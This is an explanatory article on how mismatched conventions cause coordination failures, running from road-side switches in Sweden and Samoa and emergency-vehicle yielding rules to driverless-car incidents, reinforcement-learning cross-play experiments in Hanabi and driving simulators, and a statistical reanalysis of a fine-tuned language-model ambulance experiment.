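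Roesel concluded that Sweden's switch from left-hand to right-hand traffic cut the risk of accidents, injuries and deaths by about 30 per cent, and that an earlier change would have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966. If he is correct, driving on the right was better for Swedes than driving on the left, and most of the benefit would have followed even if they had never met a foreign driver. Reduced mismatch may still explain some of the benefit, because the change also helped visitors who were used to keeping right.

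### Samoa, 2009

Samoa switched from driving on the right to driving on the left on 7 September 2009. The aim was to give people access to cheaper cars from Australia and New Zealand, where about 170,000 Samoans lived, according to Transport Business' *Samoa switches sides*. The Supreme Court of Samoa (2009), which ruled on a challenge ten days before the change was due, counted 18,789 vehicles, of which 14,541 had the wheel on the left, the side suited to driving on the right. The change therefore left 77 per cent of vehicles with the wheel on the wrong side for the new rule, whereas Sweden's change had brought its traffic into line with its cars. On Roesel's account, Samoan drivers should have become less safe even if they all adopted the new convention perfectly.

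The government used many of the same methods as Sweden, but its plan covered 248 days, compared with four years of publicity in Sweden. The plan included visits to over 150 primary schools, arrows on all the main roads and a 10 mph cut in speed limits. New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2009), reported that traffic in the capital stopped for ten minutes on the day while vehicles crossed over. A two-day public holiday kept commuters off the roads, and a three-day alcohol ban further reduced the risk of accidents.

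A group called People Against Switching Sides brought the challenge, arguing that the change would violate the constitutional right to life. Road-safety experts for both the group and the government expected more crashes. The group's experts also expected more deaths, while the government's expert thought that lower speeds would make crashes easier to survive. The judge accepted that accidents would probably increase but did not find it proven that deaths would increase. He adopted one expert's phrase, that crashes result from "a family of factors". For example, a drunk driver who forgets which side to use might have remembered if sober.

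Samoa's figures could hardly have settled the question. They showed 97 deaths in 351 reported accidents over five years, or about 19 deaths a year. If deaths occur independently, chance alone will often move a yearly total of that size up or down by four or five, so four extra deaths in a year might go unnoticed. The Swedish pedestrians who looked the wrong way suggest that the driving side also affects deaths among people crossing the road, which made up about one in five deaths. The judge treated that share as apparently unrelated to the driving side.

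The judge also claimed that head-on collisions in Sweden increased after 1967, although accidents as a whole did not. The judge thought the probable reason was that drivers with the wheel on the left have a poor view when overtaking. That explanation fits Samoa but not Sweden, where the change improved the driver's view. Lapses to the old side would be a better explanation, because they put cars directly in the path of oncoming traffic. However, the judge gave no figures for the increase, and according to other accounts, fatal collisions between cars fell.

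Samoa had no crashes on the first day, according to Transport Business. The NZ Herald reported that five days after the change, a bus on the wrong side of the road hit and critically injured a 12-year-old boy. This is the clearest case in either country of harm caused by someone following the old convention among people using the new one. However, a bus driver who knows the new rule but forgets it is different from one who never learned it.

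Later reports contain little data for measuring the effect. Two people died on Samoan roads over the following festive season, and police told RNZ that checkpoints for speed and drink-driving had reduced accidents. On the first anniversary, RNZ's correspondent in Samoa attributed most crashes since the change to careless driving. The Australian Road Research Board's *10 years since the Samoan road switch* (2019) called the change a success but gave no casualty figures. The board had reviewed the government's plans and supplied its expert witness, so it was not a neutral judge.

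### Visitors who learned on the other side

Nearly all drivers visiting from a country with the opposite rule know the local rule and intend to follow it. Their crash figures therefore measure lapses, in which habit briefly overrides knowledge. A visitor who consistently followed the home convention would meet every oncoming car head-on. Visitors are therefore an imperfect analogue of agents from a different training run, because an artificial agent with a fixed policy may not know the local rule at all.

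People in New Zealand drive on the left, and the country publishes figures on foreign drivers. RNZ (2019) reported that 34 of the country's 378 road deaths in 2017 occurred in 25 crashes involving a foreign driver, who was at fault in 18 of them. Newstalk ZB's *Revealed* (2026) reported that foreign drivers were involved in 18 of 292 deaths and about 100 of 2,400 serious-injury crashes in 2024. These shares don't show whether foreign drivers are more dangerous than local ones, because that also depends on how far each group drives.

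RNZ (2016) reported that about half of the foreign drivers at fault in crashes came from countries that keep right. Whether these drivers were more likely to cause a crash than visitors used to the left depends on how far each group drove. Their rate of at-fault crashes per kilometre would be the same if they covered half the distance driven by all foreign drivers, but more than twice as high if they covered only 30 per cent of it.

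New Zealand's crash data also include crashes in which foreign drivers failed to adjust to local conditions. Figure.NZ, which republishes official statistics, lists driving on the wrong side and misunderstanding the give-way rules among the problems in the data. Its *Fatal and injury crashes that involve an overseas licence holder* reports that foreign drivers were involved in 2.8 per cent of fatal and injury crashes in 1995 and 3.2 per cent in 1996. Crashes in which they had failed to adjust made up 0.5 and 0.8 per cent of all fatal and injury crashes in those years. Failure to adjust thus played a part in roughly a fifth of foreign drivers' crashes, and driving on the wrong side probably played a part in fewer.

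Even a record of driving on the wrong side would not prove that a foreign habit was responsible, because visitors, like New Zealanders, may cross the centre line when they cut a corner or stop paying attention. In the five years before the 2019 report, failure to keep left became a more common cause of crashes among both groups.

Fatigue after a long flight is another possible cause. The 2016 report found that very few short-term visitors crashed in their first few days and that fatigue was generally not a factor when they did. These findings count against jet lag, but the low number of early crashes also counts against old habits, which should be strongest on arrival. However, the evidence on timing is limited. NZTA, the national transport agency, warns in *Overseas licence crash statistics* that crash records do not show how long a foreign driver had been in the country. Some of these drivers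 were immigrants who had not yet changed their licences.

Figures from other places show larger differences but do not isolate the effect of driving side any better. *Causes of death among international travellers in Peru, 2017 to 2021* cites a rate of 94.1 traffic accidents per 1,000 person-years among travellers in Bermuda, against 16.6 among residents. Bermuda drives on the left, but visitors have traditionally hired mopeds, which are dangerous on either side of the road, because the island did not allow ordinary car rental. The same paper reports that international travellers made up 33 per cent of road deaths in Greece. Greece drives on the right, as do most of its visitors' home countries, so unfamiliar roads and the number of tourists are more likely explanations.

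### Making way for an emergency vehicle

When drivers hear a siren, they need a convention about where to move. An ambulance needs a continuous gap through the traffic, and the drivers ahead have only a few seconds to create one without talking to each other. Laws differ in how much they leave drivers to work out for themselves.

Section 21806 of California's Vehicle Code requires drivers to pull over to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any junction, and stop until the emergency vehicle has passed. New York has much the same rule but allows drivers to use either edge of a one-way road with at least three lanes. Section 194E of India's Motor Vehicles Act, which parliament added in 2019, penalises drivers who fail to "draw to the side of the road" for a fire engine or ambulance, but it doesn't name a side. Indian traffic keeps left, so the left edge is usually the natural choice, but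 a driver in the right-hand lane of a wide road might still comply by moving right. An experiment with fine-tuned language models is based on this contrast between American and Indian practice.

The British Highway Code leaves more to drivers' judgment. Under Rule 219, drivers should consider the emergency vehicle's route and do what is appropriate to let it pass, if necessary by pulling to the side and stopping. They should also avoid stopping before a bend or the brow of a hill. This flexibility suits Britain's narrow roads, but it makes it harder for drivers to predict what others will do.

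Section 11 of Germany's road traffic regulations requires drivers to form a rescue corridor as soon as traffic slows to walking pace on motorways, or on roads outside towns with at least two lanes in each direction. Drivers in the leftmost lane move left, and everyone else moves right. They do this before they hear a siren, so the corridor is already open when an ambulance arrives.

Suppose drivers mix these rules, and an ambulance approaches two cars travelling side by side in the same direction. The road has two lanes but is just wide enough for three vehicles.

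| Left-lane car | Right-lane car | Left edge | Middle | Right edge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pulls left | pulls left | car | car | free | path on the right |
| pulls right | pulls right | free | car | car | path on the left |
| pulls left | pulls right | car | free | car | path in the middle |
| pulls right | pulls left | too narrow | both cars | too narrow | blocked, possible collision |

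Two drivers with different rules may clear a corridor for an ambulance by accident, if the one who always pulls left is in the left lane and the one who always pulls right is in the right lane. If their lanes were swapped, they would steer into each other, so a cross-play test of these rules has to cover both arrangements.

Another problem in longer queues is that an ambulance may get stuck even if every row of cars has left a path. A row in which everyone pulls right leaves a path along the left edge, while a row that forms a German corridor leaves one in the middle. To get from one path to the other, the ambulance has to move sideways between the rows, which it can do only if they are far enough apart.

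On a road with one lane in each direction, the position of oncoming cars also matters. Suppose traffic keeps right. If a driver ahead of the ambulance and an oncoming driver both pull to their own right, they stop at opposite edges and leave the middle free. If only one pulls left, both head for the same edge and may collide, although half the road will be free if they stop in time. If both pull left, they must cross in front of each other to reach opposite edges.

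The Czech Republic changed its emergency corridor rule in October 2018 to match those of Germany and Austria. On three-lane motorways, Czech drivers had formed the gap between the middle and right-hand lanes, while German and Austrian drivers formed it between the left-hand and middle lanes. The rules agreed on two-lane motorways, and on three-lane ones they differed only for drivers in the middle lane, who moved left under the Czech rule and right under the German one.

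A single middle-lane driver who didn't follow the local rule could still close the gap. If each of 20 middle-lane drivers has a 95 per cent chance of following the rule, all 20 follow it only 36 per cent of the time. The change removed the conflict for foreign drivers, but Czech drivers had to give up a habit that had worked among themselves.

### Driverless cars

Cars in a driverless fleet normally run the same software, so two of them are unlikely to clash because they learned different conventions. They can still obstruct each other, because identical rules tend to produce identical actions and some encounters require different ones. For example, if two cars meet at a narrow street and each waits for the other to enter, neither will move.

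Jakob Foerster, who helped to develop other-play, posted a video in July 2024 of a stand-off between two Waymo robotaxis. Hayler and colleagues, who include Foerster, say that deployed Waymo cars have failed to break ties, and they test language models on a narrow tunnel that poses the same problem. Failed tie-breaking is a more plausible explanation for such a stand-off than convention mismatch, but a video cannot confirm it, because a car waiting for another car looks the same from outside as a car waiting for instructions from a remote operator.

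Another problem within Waymo's fleet appeared in August 2024, when its cars repeatedly honked at each other at night in a San Francisco parking lot. Waymo had programmed them to honk when another vehicle reversed too close. The company said the feature had worked well in the city, but it had not expected the cars to honk so often in its own lots. It then changed the software. This was a planning fault rather than convention mismatch, because all the cars were following the same rule, which had been designed with other people's cars in mind.

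In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. A junction without lights needs a convention about who goes first, and Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo, some of them also sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the number of requests caused delays. The company's explanation was therefore a fault in planning and operations rather than a failure to coordinate. The delays still made coordination harder, because human drivers had to guess when a stationary car would move.

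An earlier collision with a fire engine is harder to classify. In August 2023, a car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-car company, entered a San Francisco junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine responding to an emergency. The fire engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light. Cruise said that the car had detected the fire engine, but that the engine's path was harder to predict because it was in the oncoming lane. This points to a fault in prediction, but experienced drivers expect fire engines to leave their lane, and a car not programmed to allow for this lacks part of the local convention.

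The driving side is simpler for developers, because the law specifies it and they can give every car the rule before it arrives. Waymo began work in Tokyo, its first city with left-hand traffic, in 2025, with drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu operating the cars manually to collect data. Later that year it announced plans for London. Wayve, a British company that trained its system on British roads, switched to right-hand traffic when it began testing in San Francisco in 2024.

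Both companies know which side other drivers will use, but they have more to learn about local customs that no law fully describes, such as the meaning of flashed headlights. One remedy researchers have tried is a language model that looks up the local traffic law, but it can find only written rules.

To attribute a crash or stand-off to convention mismatch, an investigator would need to show that each party saw the other and correctly followed its own rule, and that the encounter would have gone well if both had followed the same rule, whichever of the two it was. Police reports seldom contain enough information for this, and a driver may not remember whether he forgot the rule or failed to see the other car. A driverless-car company is better placed, because it can check what its cars detected and replay the encounter in a simulator with one car's rule changed. Outsiders with only a video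 or a company statement cannot run that test, though researchers can run it on agents they train themselves.

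## Experiments with agents trained by reinforcement learning

### The standard test

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually adjusts its policy to earn more. The agent starts from random settings and tries many of its early actions at random, and a number called the random seed determines these random choices. Researchers train agents several times with the same code and task but a different seed each time. They then compare how well agents do with partners from their own run (self-play) and with partners from other runs (cross-play). If agents do well in self-play and badly in cross-play, they have probably learned conventions that depend on the seed.

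Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, trained ten pairs of agents by self-play on the cat-and-dog signalling game, then paired each sender with every guesser. About half the pairings earned 10 points and the rest lost 10. The same agent could do perfectly with one stranger and fail completely with another, whereas an incompetent agent would have done poorly with everyone.

Results from longer games are harder to interpret because unfamiliar situations can lower the score even if the agents' conventions agree. A few weak runs can also pull down the average. Wolski and colleagues found that three of the eight agents they trained with one version of their program were noticeably weaker. In a full grid, 36 of the 56 cross-play cells would include at least one of those three. The 56 scores would also come from only eight runs, so treating them as independent would make the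 average look more precise than it is. Wolski and colleagues therefore calculated margins of error by pairing each run with only one other run of the same version.

Changing only the seed may also make the test too easy, because two companies that agreed on a training method would still write their own code. Wolski and colleagues imitated this by training other-play agents for a cooperative game called Yokai with 11 versions of the program, which differed in details such as the type of neural network and the number of layers. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from another run of the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different version, a difference well within the margin of error. The usual test therefore seems adequate for other-play in this game. But one team wrote all 11 versions, and separate teams might have interpreted the method in ways that one team would not think of.

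### Hanabi

Much of the research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards but their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, numbered 1 to 5, and the team must build a stack of each color in order. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of eight shared hint tokens to point out all the cards of one color or one number in a partner's hand. Playing a card out of order costs the team one of its three lives. The team scores a point for each card it plays correctly, up to 25, and normally scores zero if it loses all its lives.

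A hint always conveys a fact, such as which of a player's cards are blue, but players can also give it a private meaning. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), "blue" means that the partner should play the first card from the left. This saves hints if both players know the meaning, but a stranger will only learn where his blue cards are. If a pair gives each of the five colors a different meaning, it can assign the meanings in 120 ways, all equally good.

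In 2020, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three seeds per design. The baseline method was the Simplified Action Decoder, then the leading learning algorithm for Hanabi. The other three methods added other-play, a prediction task or both. Other-play shuffled the colors separately for each agent. In the prediction task, agents classified each of their own cards as playable, safe to discard or unknown. Each pair of agents played 10,000 games.

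| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Ordinary + other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Ordinary + prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Ordinary + prediction task + other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Ordinary agents scored almost 24 with their own partners and less than 3 with agents from other training runs. Hu and colleagues looked at how the agents responded to each hint and found that their conventions conflicted. One agent hinted a certain color to tell its partner to discard the first card, but an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. A few mistakes like this are enough to lose the game.

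Symmetry between the colors explains only part of the gap. The prediction task doesn't stop agents from treating colors differently, yet it raised the cross-play score by 15 points. Hu and colleagues thought the task encouraged agents to act on what they actually knew about their cards. Other-play added almost 13 points without the prediction task but only 4.4 with it.

Other-play alone left a gap of more than 8 points, and agents with more complicated networks scored worse in cross-play. One agent used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colors doesn't affect this code, so other-play doesn't discourage it. Treutlein and colleagues suggested that the gap may come from the method itself rather than imperfect training, because several incompatible policies can be equally good under other-play.

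Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with an agent trained by self-play. Teams with the other-play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games, while teams with the self-play agent averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 per cent. Teams in this test kept their points after losing their lives. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed only in their seed, so a good cross-play score did not guarantee good results with people. Some of the drop may reflect the players' skill, since they knew the game but were not experts.

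### Training agents without private codes

Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, nearly closed the large gap of 2020 by changing how an agent interprets its partner's moves. During training, the agent assumes that a fixed policy, π₀, chose all the past actions and that everyone will follow the new policy, π₁, from now on. If π₀ chooses at random, the agent can infer nothing from a past action about what the partner knew. It can then rely only on facts that the game has revealed, such as the color of a card.

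More precisely, let *h* be everything the agent has seen so far, and let τ be a full history of the game, including what the agent could not see. The agent values its position as

*V*(*h*) = the average of *V*<sub>π₁</sub>(τ) over all τ consistent with *h*

where *V*<sub>π₁</sub>(τ) is the return from following π₁ after τ. The average weights each τ by how likely it would be if everyone had followed π₀ up to that point.

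In the cat-and-dog game, this rule leads agents to avoid the light. The sender can switch on the light without losing points, quit for 1 point, or lose 5 points to remove a barrier and let the guesser see the animal. The guesser can quit for 0.5 or make a guess, which gains 10 if right and loses 10 if wrong. If he assumes that the sender acts at random, he learns nothing about the animal from the light. A guess is then worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0, so he quits. The sender can expect 0.5 from using the light, 1 from quitting and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier. Off-belief agents learned to remove the barrier and earned 5 points with both their own partners and strangers. A private code earns 10 when the partner shares it, but self-play agents averaged about 0 with strangers.

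Researchers can repeat the procedure by using the trained policy as the next π₀. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them, and a level 1 agent shares useful facts instead of acting at random. The level 2 agent can infer, for example, that a partner who passes up a good-looking move probably knows a reason not to make it. Higher levels bring back some conventions, but every run derives them from the same starting point. Hu and colleagues proved that, if players take turns, each level has only one solution for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices.

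Experiments in two-player Hanabi compared off-belief learning with other-play, using the same type of network for both. They also paired agents trained by each method with an agent trained to imitate people's games on an online board-game site.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the imitation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
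| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

In two-player Hanabi, level 1 agents can earn almost 21 points without inferring anything from each other's choices, so conventions add only about 3 points. With three players, off-belief agents averaged 23.02 in cross-play, while other-play agents averaged 17.36.

Even when every run of a method reaches the same policy, that policy may not work well with other partners. The level 4 agents scored 21.78 with an agent that mainly gave hints about color but only 14.46 with one that preferred hints about number. Other-play agents scored only 4.05 with the color agent but 22.81 with the number agent, which was also trained with other-play.

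Off-belief learning also doesn't determine which side of the road to drive on. In the plain driving game, both drivers act at once, so there are no past actions to interpret and the method is the same as self-play. Different runs can therefore settle on different sides. Hu and colleagues suggest treating the drivers as if they moved in turn, with the second unable to see the first driver's choice. This gives a unique solution, but if π₀ is random, the second driver expects the first to be on either side with equal probability. Neither side is then better for either driver, and the solution is for both to choose a side at random, with equal probability.

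High-entropy training, which rewards agents for keeping their choices varied, achieves similar results in Hanabi with a simpler change. When Forkel and colleagues set the weight of this reward to 0.01, agents had their highest self-play scores but very low cross-play scores. At 0.05, self-play scores fell slightly and cross-play scores rose almost to the same level. These agents outscored all three versions of off-belief learning in the comparison in two-player games, and beat the previous record of 23.02 in three-player games. Small gaps between self-play and cross-play scores remained with three or more players.

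The method also takes less computing time. One run for two-player Hanabi took more than 40 hours on a single graphics processor, while training an off-belief agent to level 6 took more than 240. However, Hanabi gives agents much shared information that they can use without a private code, and some coordination problems don't provide this.

### Preparing agents for other people's conventions

Other-play, off-belief learning and high-entropy training help agents avoid arbitrary conventions. These methods are most useful if the partner has avoided such conventions too. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* instead prepares an agent to meet partners that already have them.

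The method trains a learner with a group of already trained partners whose policies stay fixed. Before each game, the program draws a random symmetry and uses it to relabel everything the learner sees and does. To the learner, this is the same as meeting a partner with a different convention. For example, if all the partners keep left, the program would mirror the road in half of the games, and the learner would meet drivers who keep right. It would have to watch which side the other driver used and do the same.

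A two-round game with ten levers shows the benefit of augmentation. One learner trained without augmentation, alongside five partners who each always pulled a different lever. It guessed its partner's lever one time in five in the first round and copied its partner in the second, for an average score of 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. When it then met partners who used all ten levers, its first guess was right one time in ten, and it had learned to copy only the five familiar levers, so its average fell to 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. A learner trained with augmentation had seen all ten levers in use and averaged 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 in both training and testing.

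The improvement in Hanabi was smaller. With unfamiliar self-play agents, augmentation raised the average score from 13.09 to 15.40 for learners trained with six such agents, and from 8.15 to 9.12 for learners trained with only one. Shuffling the colors can turn one color code into many others, but it can't create conventions that have nothing to do with color, so learners still needed a variety of partners to prepare them for those.

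Preparing for arbitrary conventions can make an agent play worse with partners that have none. The augmented learners gave fewer color hints because an unfamiliar partner might misread them. Off-belief agents don't misread color hints, and they need color information for about 65 per cent of the cards they play. Augmentation therefore lowered the scores of learners paired with off-belief agents. It also did not significantly help learners that both trained and played with other-play agents, whose policies already treated the colors alike.

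### Agreeing during the encounter

An agent can only adapt to its partner's convention if the partner has one. In the five-card game that Benintendi and colleagues designed, other-play leaves both agents guessing. Their method, MATE, lets the agents reach agreement while they play. It has three parts:

1. Each agent produces a map of how much attention it is giving to each part of the scene. Its partner receives this map at the next step, translated into the partner's own labels.
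2. A training signal directs each agent's attention to the objects its partner is about to attend to. It counts only objects that matter to the task, such as the cards.
3. Other-play shuffles the labels to stop agents from settling on a favorite color or position.

In the card game, the agents had seven steps to point at cards before each made a private choice. Over 48 training runs, MATE agents picked the same card 87 per cent of the time with their own partners and 82 per cent of the time with strangers, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Self-play agents always matched with their own partners but matched only at the rate of chance with strangers. Other-play agents did no better than chance with either, and high-entropy training did not beat chance with strangers at any of the wide range of settings Benintendi and colleagues tried. Removing any one of MATE's three parts reduced its score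 with strangers to chance.

Agents using MATE pass each other information directly from inside their networks, so two developers would have to agree on the form of the attention map and provide a way to send it. Oncoming drivers can sometimes see where the other is looking, but less precisely than an attention map would show. The training signal also requires a program that can pick out the relevant objects. Benintendi and colleagues did not test the method with people.

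In a second task, two agents had 50 steps to collect apples on a grid, and both had to be at an apple to pick it up. Self-play agents scored 0.356 with their own partners and 0.229 with strangers, while MATE agents scored 0.460 and 0.446. Usually several apples were equally good targets, and other-play agents often wasted time because each attended to the apples near itself.

The third task came from OvercookedV2, a 2025 revision of a cooking game that researchers often use to test zero-shot coordination. In the original Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen and have the same information, so they don't need a code for sharing hidden information. They can still get in each other's way, but a low cross-play score could come from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible conventions. OvercookedV2 limits what each cook can see and gives them different information. In the kitchen that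 Benintendi and colleagues used, only one cook knew the recipe, and the other had to work it out from the ingredients its partner carried.

Cross-play scores in this kitchen were 104 for self-play agents, 117 for other-play, 125 for high-entropy training and 132 for MATE. The margins of error were 11 points for other-play and 14 for high-entropy training, so MATE's lead over both is uncertain. MATE also had less opportunity to share attention than in the card game, because it does so only where the cooks' fields of view overlap, and they overlapped for only 262 of the 400 steps.

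In an earlier test, other-play had a cross-play score of 47. Benintendi and colleagues attribute their higher score to a change in what the agents saw. The earlier agents saw the kitchen from a fixed viewpoint and could form habits tied to particular positions, whereas the new agents had a view centred on themselves. The two set-ups are not directly comparable, but the 70-point difference between them is much larger than the 28 points between the best and worst methods in the new test. Seemingly minor choices about an agent's input can therefore affect cross-play more than the training method.

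### Simulated roads

Experiments with card games and simulated kitchens show that agents trained in separate runs can learn incompatible conventions, but not whether this happens with the rules of the road. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) tested whether simulated cars would develop such rules if nobody programmed them. Each car gained 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road, with smaller penalties for slow progress and jerky movements. The rewards did not favor driving on the left or the right. The cars sensed their surroundings with a simulated laser scanner, which the researchers made less reliable by randomly deleting some of its readings.

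Cars trained in groups of eight at a crossroads formed two lanes, both on the right-hand side of the road. Smaller groups circled the junction as if it were a roundabout. Losing 25 or 50 per cent of sensor readings made the cars keep to their lanes more consistently, but with 75 per cent missing, they didn't learn to drive well. Lanes are most useful when there are many other cars and a driver can't see exactly what they are doing.

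The cars also learned other rules. At a junction copied from a real street, the first car to arrive left first about 85 per cent of the time. On a one-way highway, faster cars moved to the right and slower ones to the left, the reverse of the usual practice in countries that drive on the right.

These results show that a group can develop a convention, but not that different groups develop different ones. All the cars in each experiment shared one network, so they were in effect driving with copies of themselves. Pal and colleagues did not pair cars from different runs or report how many runs kept left and how many kept right. One run that keeps right is weak evidence of what the next will do. Even if five runs all kept right, that could be chance, since five runs that each picked a side at random would all pick the same side one time in 16.

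The traffic light experiment suggests more strongly that runs can differ. The cars saw each state of the light as a number rather than a color, and nothing told them which number meant "stop". For each trained policy, Pal and colleagues had to work out which number served as red, yellow or green by watching how the cars drove. They probably wouldn't have needed to do this if every run had given the numbers the same meanings. A car that treated 0 as red would be dangerous at a junction with cars that treated 0 as green, though nobody tested such a pairing.

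*Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022) compared self-play with cross-play in a driving simulator. The simulator used recordings of real traffic made by Waymo's cars, divided into 134,453 nine-second scenes. For the first second, every vehicle repeated what its human driver had done. Trained agents then took over up to 20 of the moving vehicles and had eight seconds to reach where the human driver had ended up, at about the same speed and facing the same way. Any other vehicles continued to follow the recording. Each agent could see 80 metres ahead within a 120-degree cone, unless something blocked its view.

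Vinitsky and colleagues reported that there did not appear to be a zero-shot coordination problem "at this level of agent capability". The design of the task probably explains much of this. The cars' starting positions and goals were on the correct side of the road, and the cars were already moving in the right direction. An agent that headed for its goal would usually follow the local convention without having learned it. In scenes with more than 20 vehicles to control, agents from every run could also adapt to the same recorded human driving.

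The researchers had removed scenes with traffic lights, and many of the remaining scenes took place at roundabouts, in parking lots or at junctions without signals, which left some ambiguity about who should go first. But the cars' recorded positions and speeds usually differed, and that may have been enough to decide the order. A harder test would place two cars at equal distances from a narrow gap, or send them towards each other down the middle of an unmarked road with goals straight ahead.

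The agents' limited skill may also explain the absence of a gap. They coordinated much worse than human drivers and had particular trouble in scenes where many cars had to interact. If agents often crash or miss their goals with their own partners, their performance has less room to drop when they change partners, so a clash of conventions might only become visible once they drive better.

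## The experiment with fine-tuned language models and an emergency vehicle

For a case study in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues chose the agents' conventions themselves instead of letting the agents develop their own, as in the reinforcement-learning experiments. They fine-tuned one language model to pull right for an emergency vehicle and another to pull left. The two models then chose moves for two cars on the same road with an ambulance behind them. The cars blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 when pairs of copies without the fine-tuning chose the moves.

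### How the experiment worked

A language model is a program that has learned to continue text by processing a very large amount of it. The experiment used three models from the American company OpenAI: GPT-3.5, the more capable GPT-4, and GPT-4 Vision, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It had five steps:

1. GPT-4 wrote two sets of questions and answers about driving, one based on American rules and the other on Indian rules. They covered the use of emergency lanes, how to yield, and related manoeuvres.
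2. People reviewed the questions and answers.
3. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) one GPT-3.5 model on each set.
4. GPT-4 Vision looked at a simulated road scene and described it in words.
5. Both fine-tuned models received the description, and each chose an action such as "move to right lane" or "maintain speed".

The American examples told drivers to yield to the right and the Indian ones to the left, although India's statute doesn't specify a side. Both drivers worked from the same description of the scene, so they could not clash merely because one had noticed the ambulance and the other hadn't, but a mistake in the description could mislead both. Some robots divide the work similarly, with one model describing what the camera sees and another planning the next action.

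In every scene, an emergency vehicle approached two cars from behind on a two-lane road. Hammond and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the cars made conflicting moves that blocked the emergency vehicle. If both cars move into the right lane, the left lane is free, but if they stop side by side in different lanes, the emergency vehicle is stuck. On a road wide enough for three vehicles, the same moves could leave a path down the middle, so the failure rate depends on the road as well as the drivers' rules.

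Hammond and colleagues called the experiment simple and warned that it may not reflect real cases with complex sensors or continuous control. A real driver can move over by half a metre or speed up to open a gap, but a model that picks one named action cannot make such adjustments.

### What 40 runs can show

With only 40 runs for each pair, the true failure rates could differ noticeably from the observed ones. The usual margin of error works badly when a rate is close to zero. For 2 failures in 40, it would give a range from −2 to 12 per cent, and a negative failure rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the ends of the interval are

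( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ] ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

| Pair | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-tuned with India-tuned | 31 of 40 | 77.5% | 62–88% |
| Two untuned copies | 2 of 40 | 5% | 1–17% |

The rates differ by 72.5 percentage points, and combining the two intervals gives a range of about 54 to 83 points for the difference. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a difference this large.

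These intervals assume that the 40 runs were independent, which would not be true if several runs used the same scene. If the runs came from ten scenes, with four runs each, and the results within a scene had a correlation of 0.5, the 40 runs would carry only as much information as 16 independent ones. The interval for the tuned pair would widen to about 53–91 per cent and the one for the untuned pair would reach up to 27 per cent, so the two would still not overlap. All the scenes posed the same basic problem, however many there were, so the results are weak evidence of how the pairs would do at junctions, on wider roads or in queues of cars.

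### A simple model of the result

The researchers had chosen rules that conflict, so two models that followed them perfectly should have failed nearly every time. The experiment mainly tested whether the models would apply the rules they had learned from questions and answers to a described scene, and whether anything in the scene would lead them to depart from those rules.

A simple calculation, which is not part of Hammond and colleagues' analysis, gives a rough idea of how firmly the models followed their rules. Assume that each car can only move left or right, that the models choose independently, and that they block the ambulance whenever they choose different sides. Let *q* be the probability that each tuned model obeys its own rule. The cars go to different sides if both models obey or if both disobey, so

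*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.775

This gives a *q* of about 0.87. The ends of the interval for the failure rate correspond to values of 0.75 and 0.93.

The untuned copies have no opposing rules, so assume instead that they share a default side and that each chooses it with probability *s*. They clash only if one follows the default and the other doesn't:

2*s*(1 − *s*) = 0.05

Here *s* is about 0.97, with a range of 0.91 to 0.99. If the models had picked left or right at random, with equal chances, either pair would have failed about half the time, and only about one in 3,000 sets of 40 runs would have had 31 or more failures. Under these assumptions, fine-tuning did more than make the models' choices between left and right erratic.

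Under the same assumptions, two cars that both used the US-tuned model would clash if one obeyed and the other didn't, which has probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), or 22.5 per cent. That is much less than 77.5 per cent but more than four times the rate for the untuned copies. On this estimate, opposite rules account for 55 points of the 72.5-point difference. The other 17.5 points arise because the tuned models were less consistent than the original.

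### The missing pairs

Hammond and colleagues give no results for two US-tuned models or two India-tuned models, so nobody can check this estimate. Their comparison also changes both the fine-tuning and the pairing. The untuned model was paired with a copy of itself, as in self-play, while each tuned model was paired with a model trained differently, as in cross-play. Some of the extra failures could therefore be due to fine-tuning itself, which can make a model worse at tasks its new training examples don't cover.

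At least three explanations fit the observed rate of 77.5 per cent, and they predict different results for the missing pairs:

| Explanation | US with India | US with US | India with India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models obey their rules 87% of the time | 77.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| The US model always obeys, the India model 77.5% of the time | 77.5% | 0% | 35% |
| Fine-tuning damaged both models, and the rules don't matter | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |

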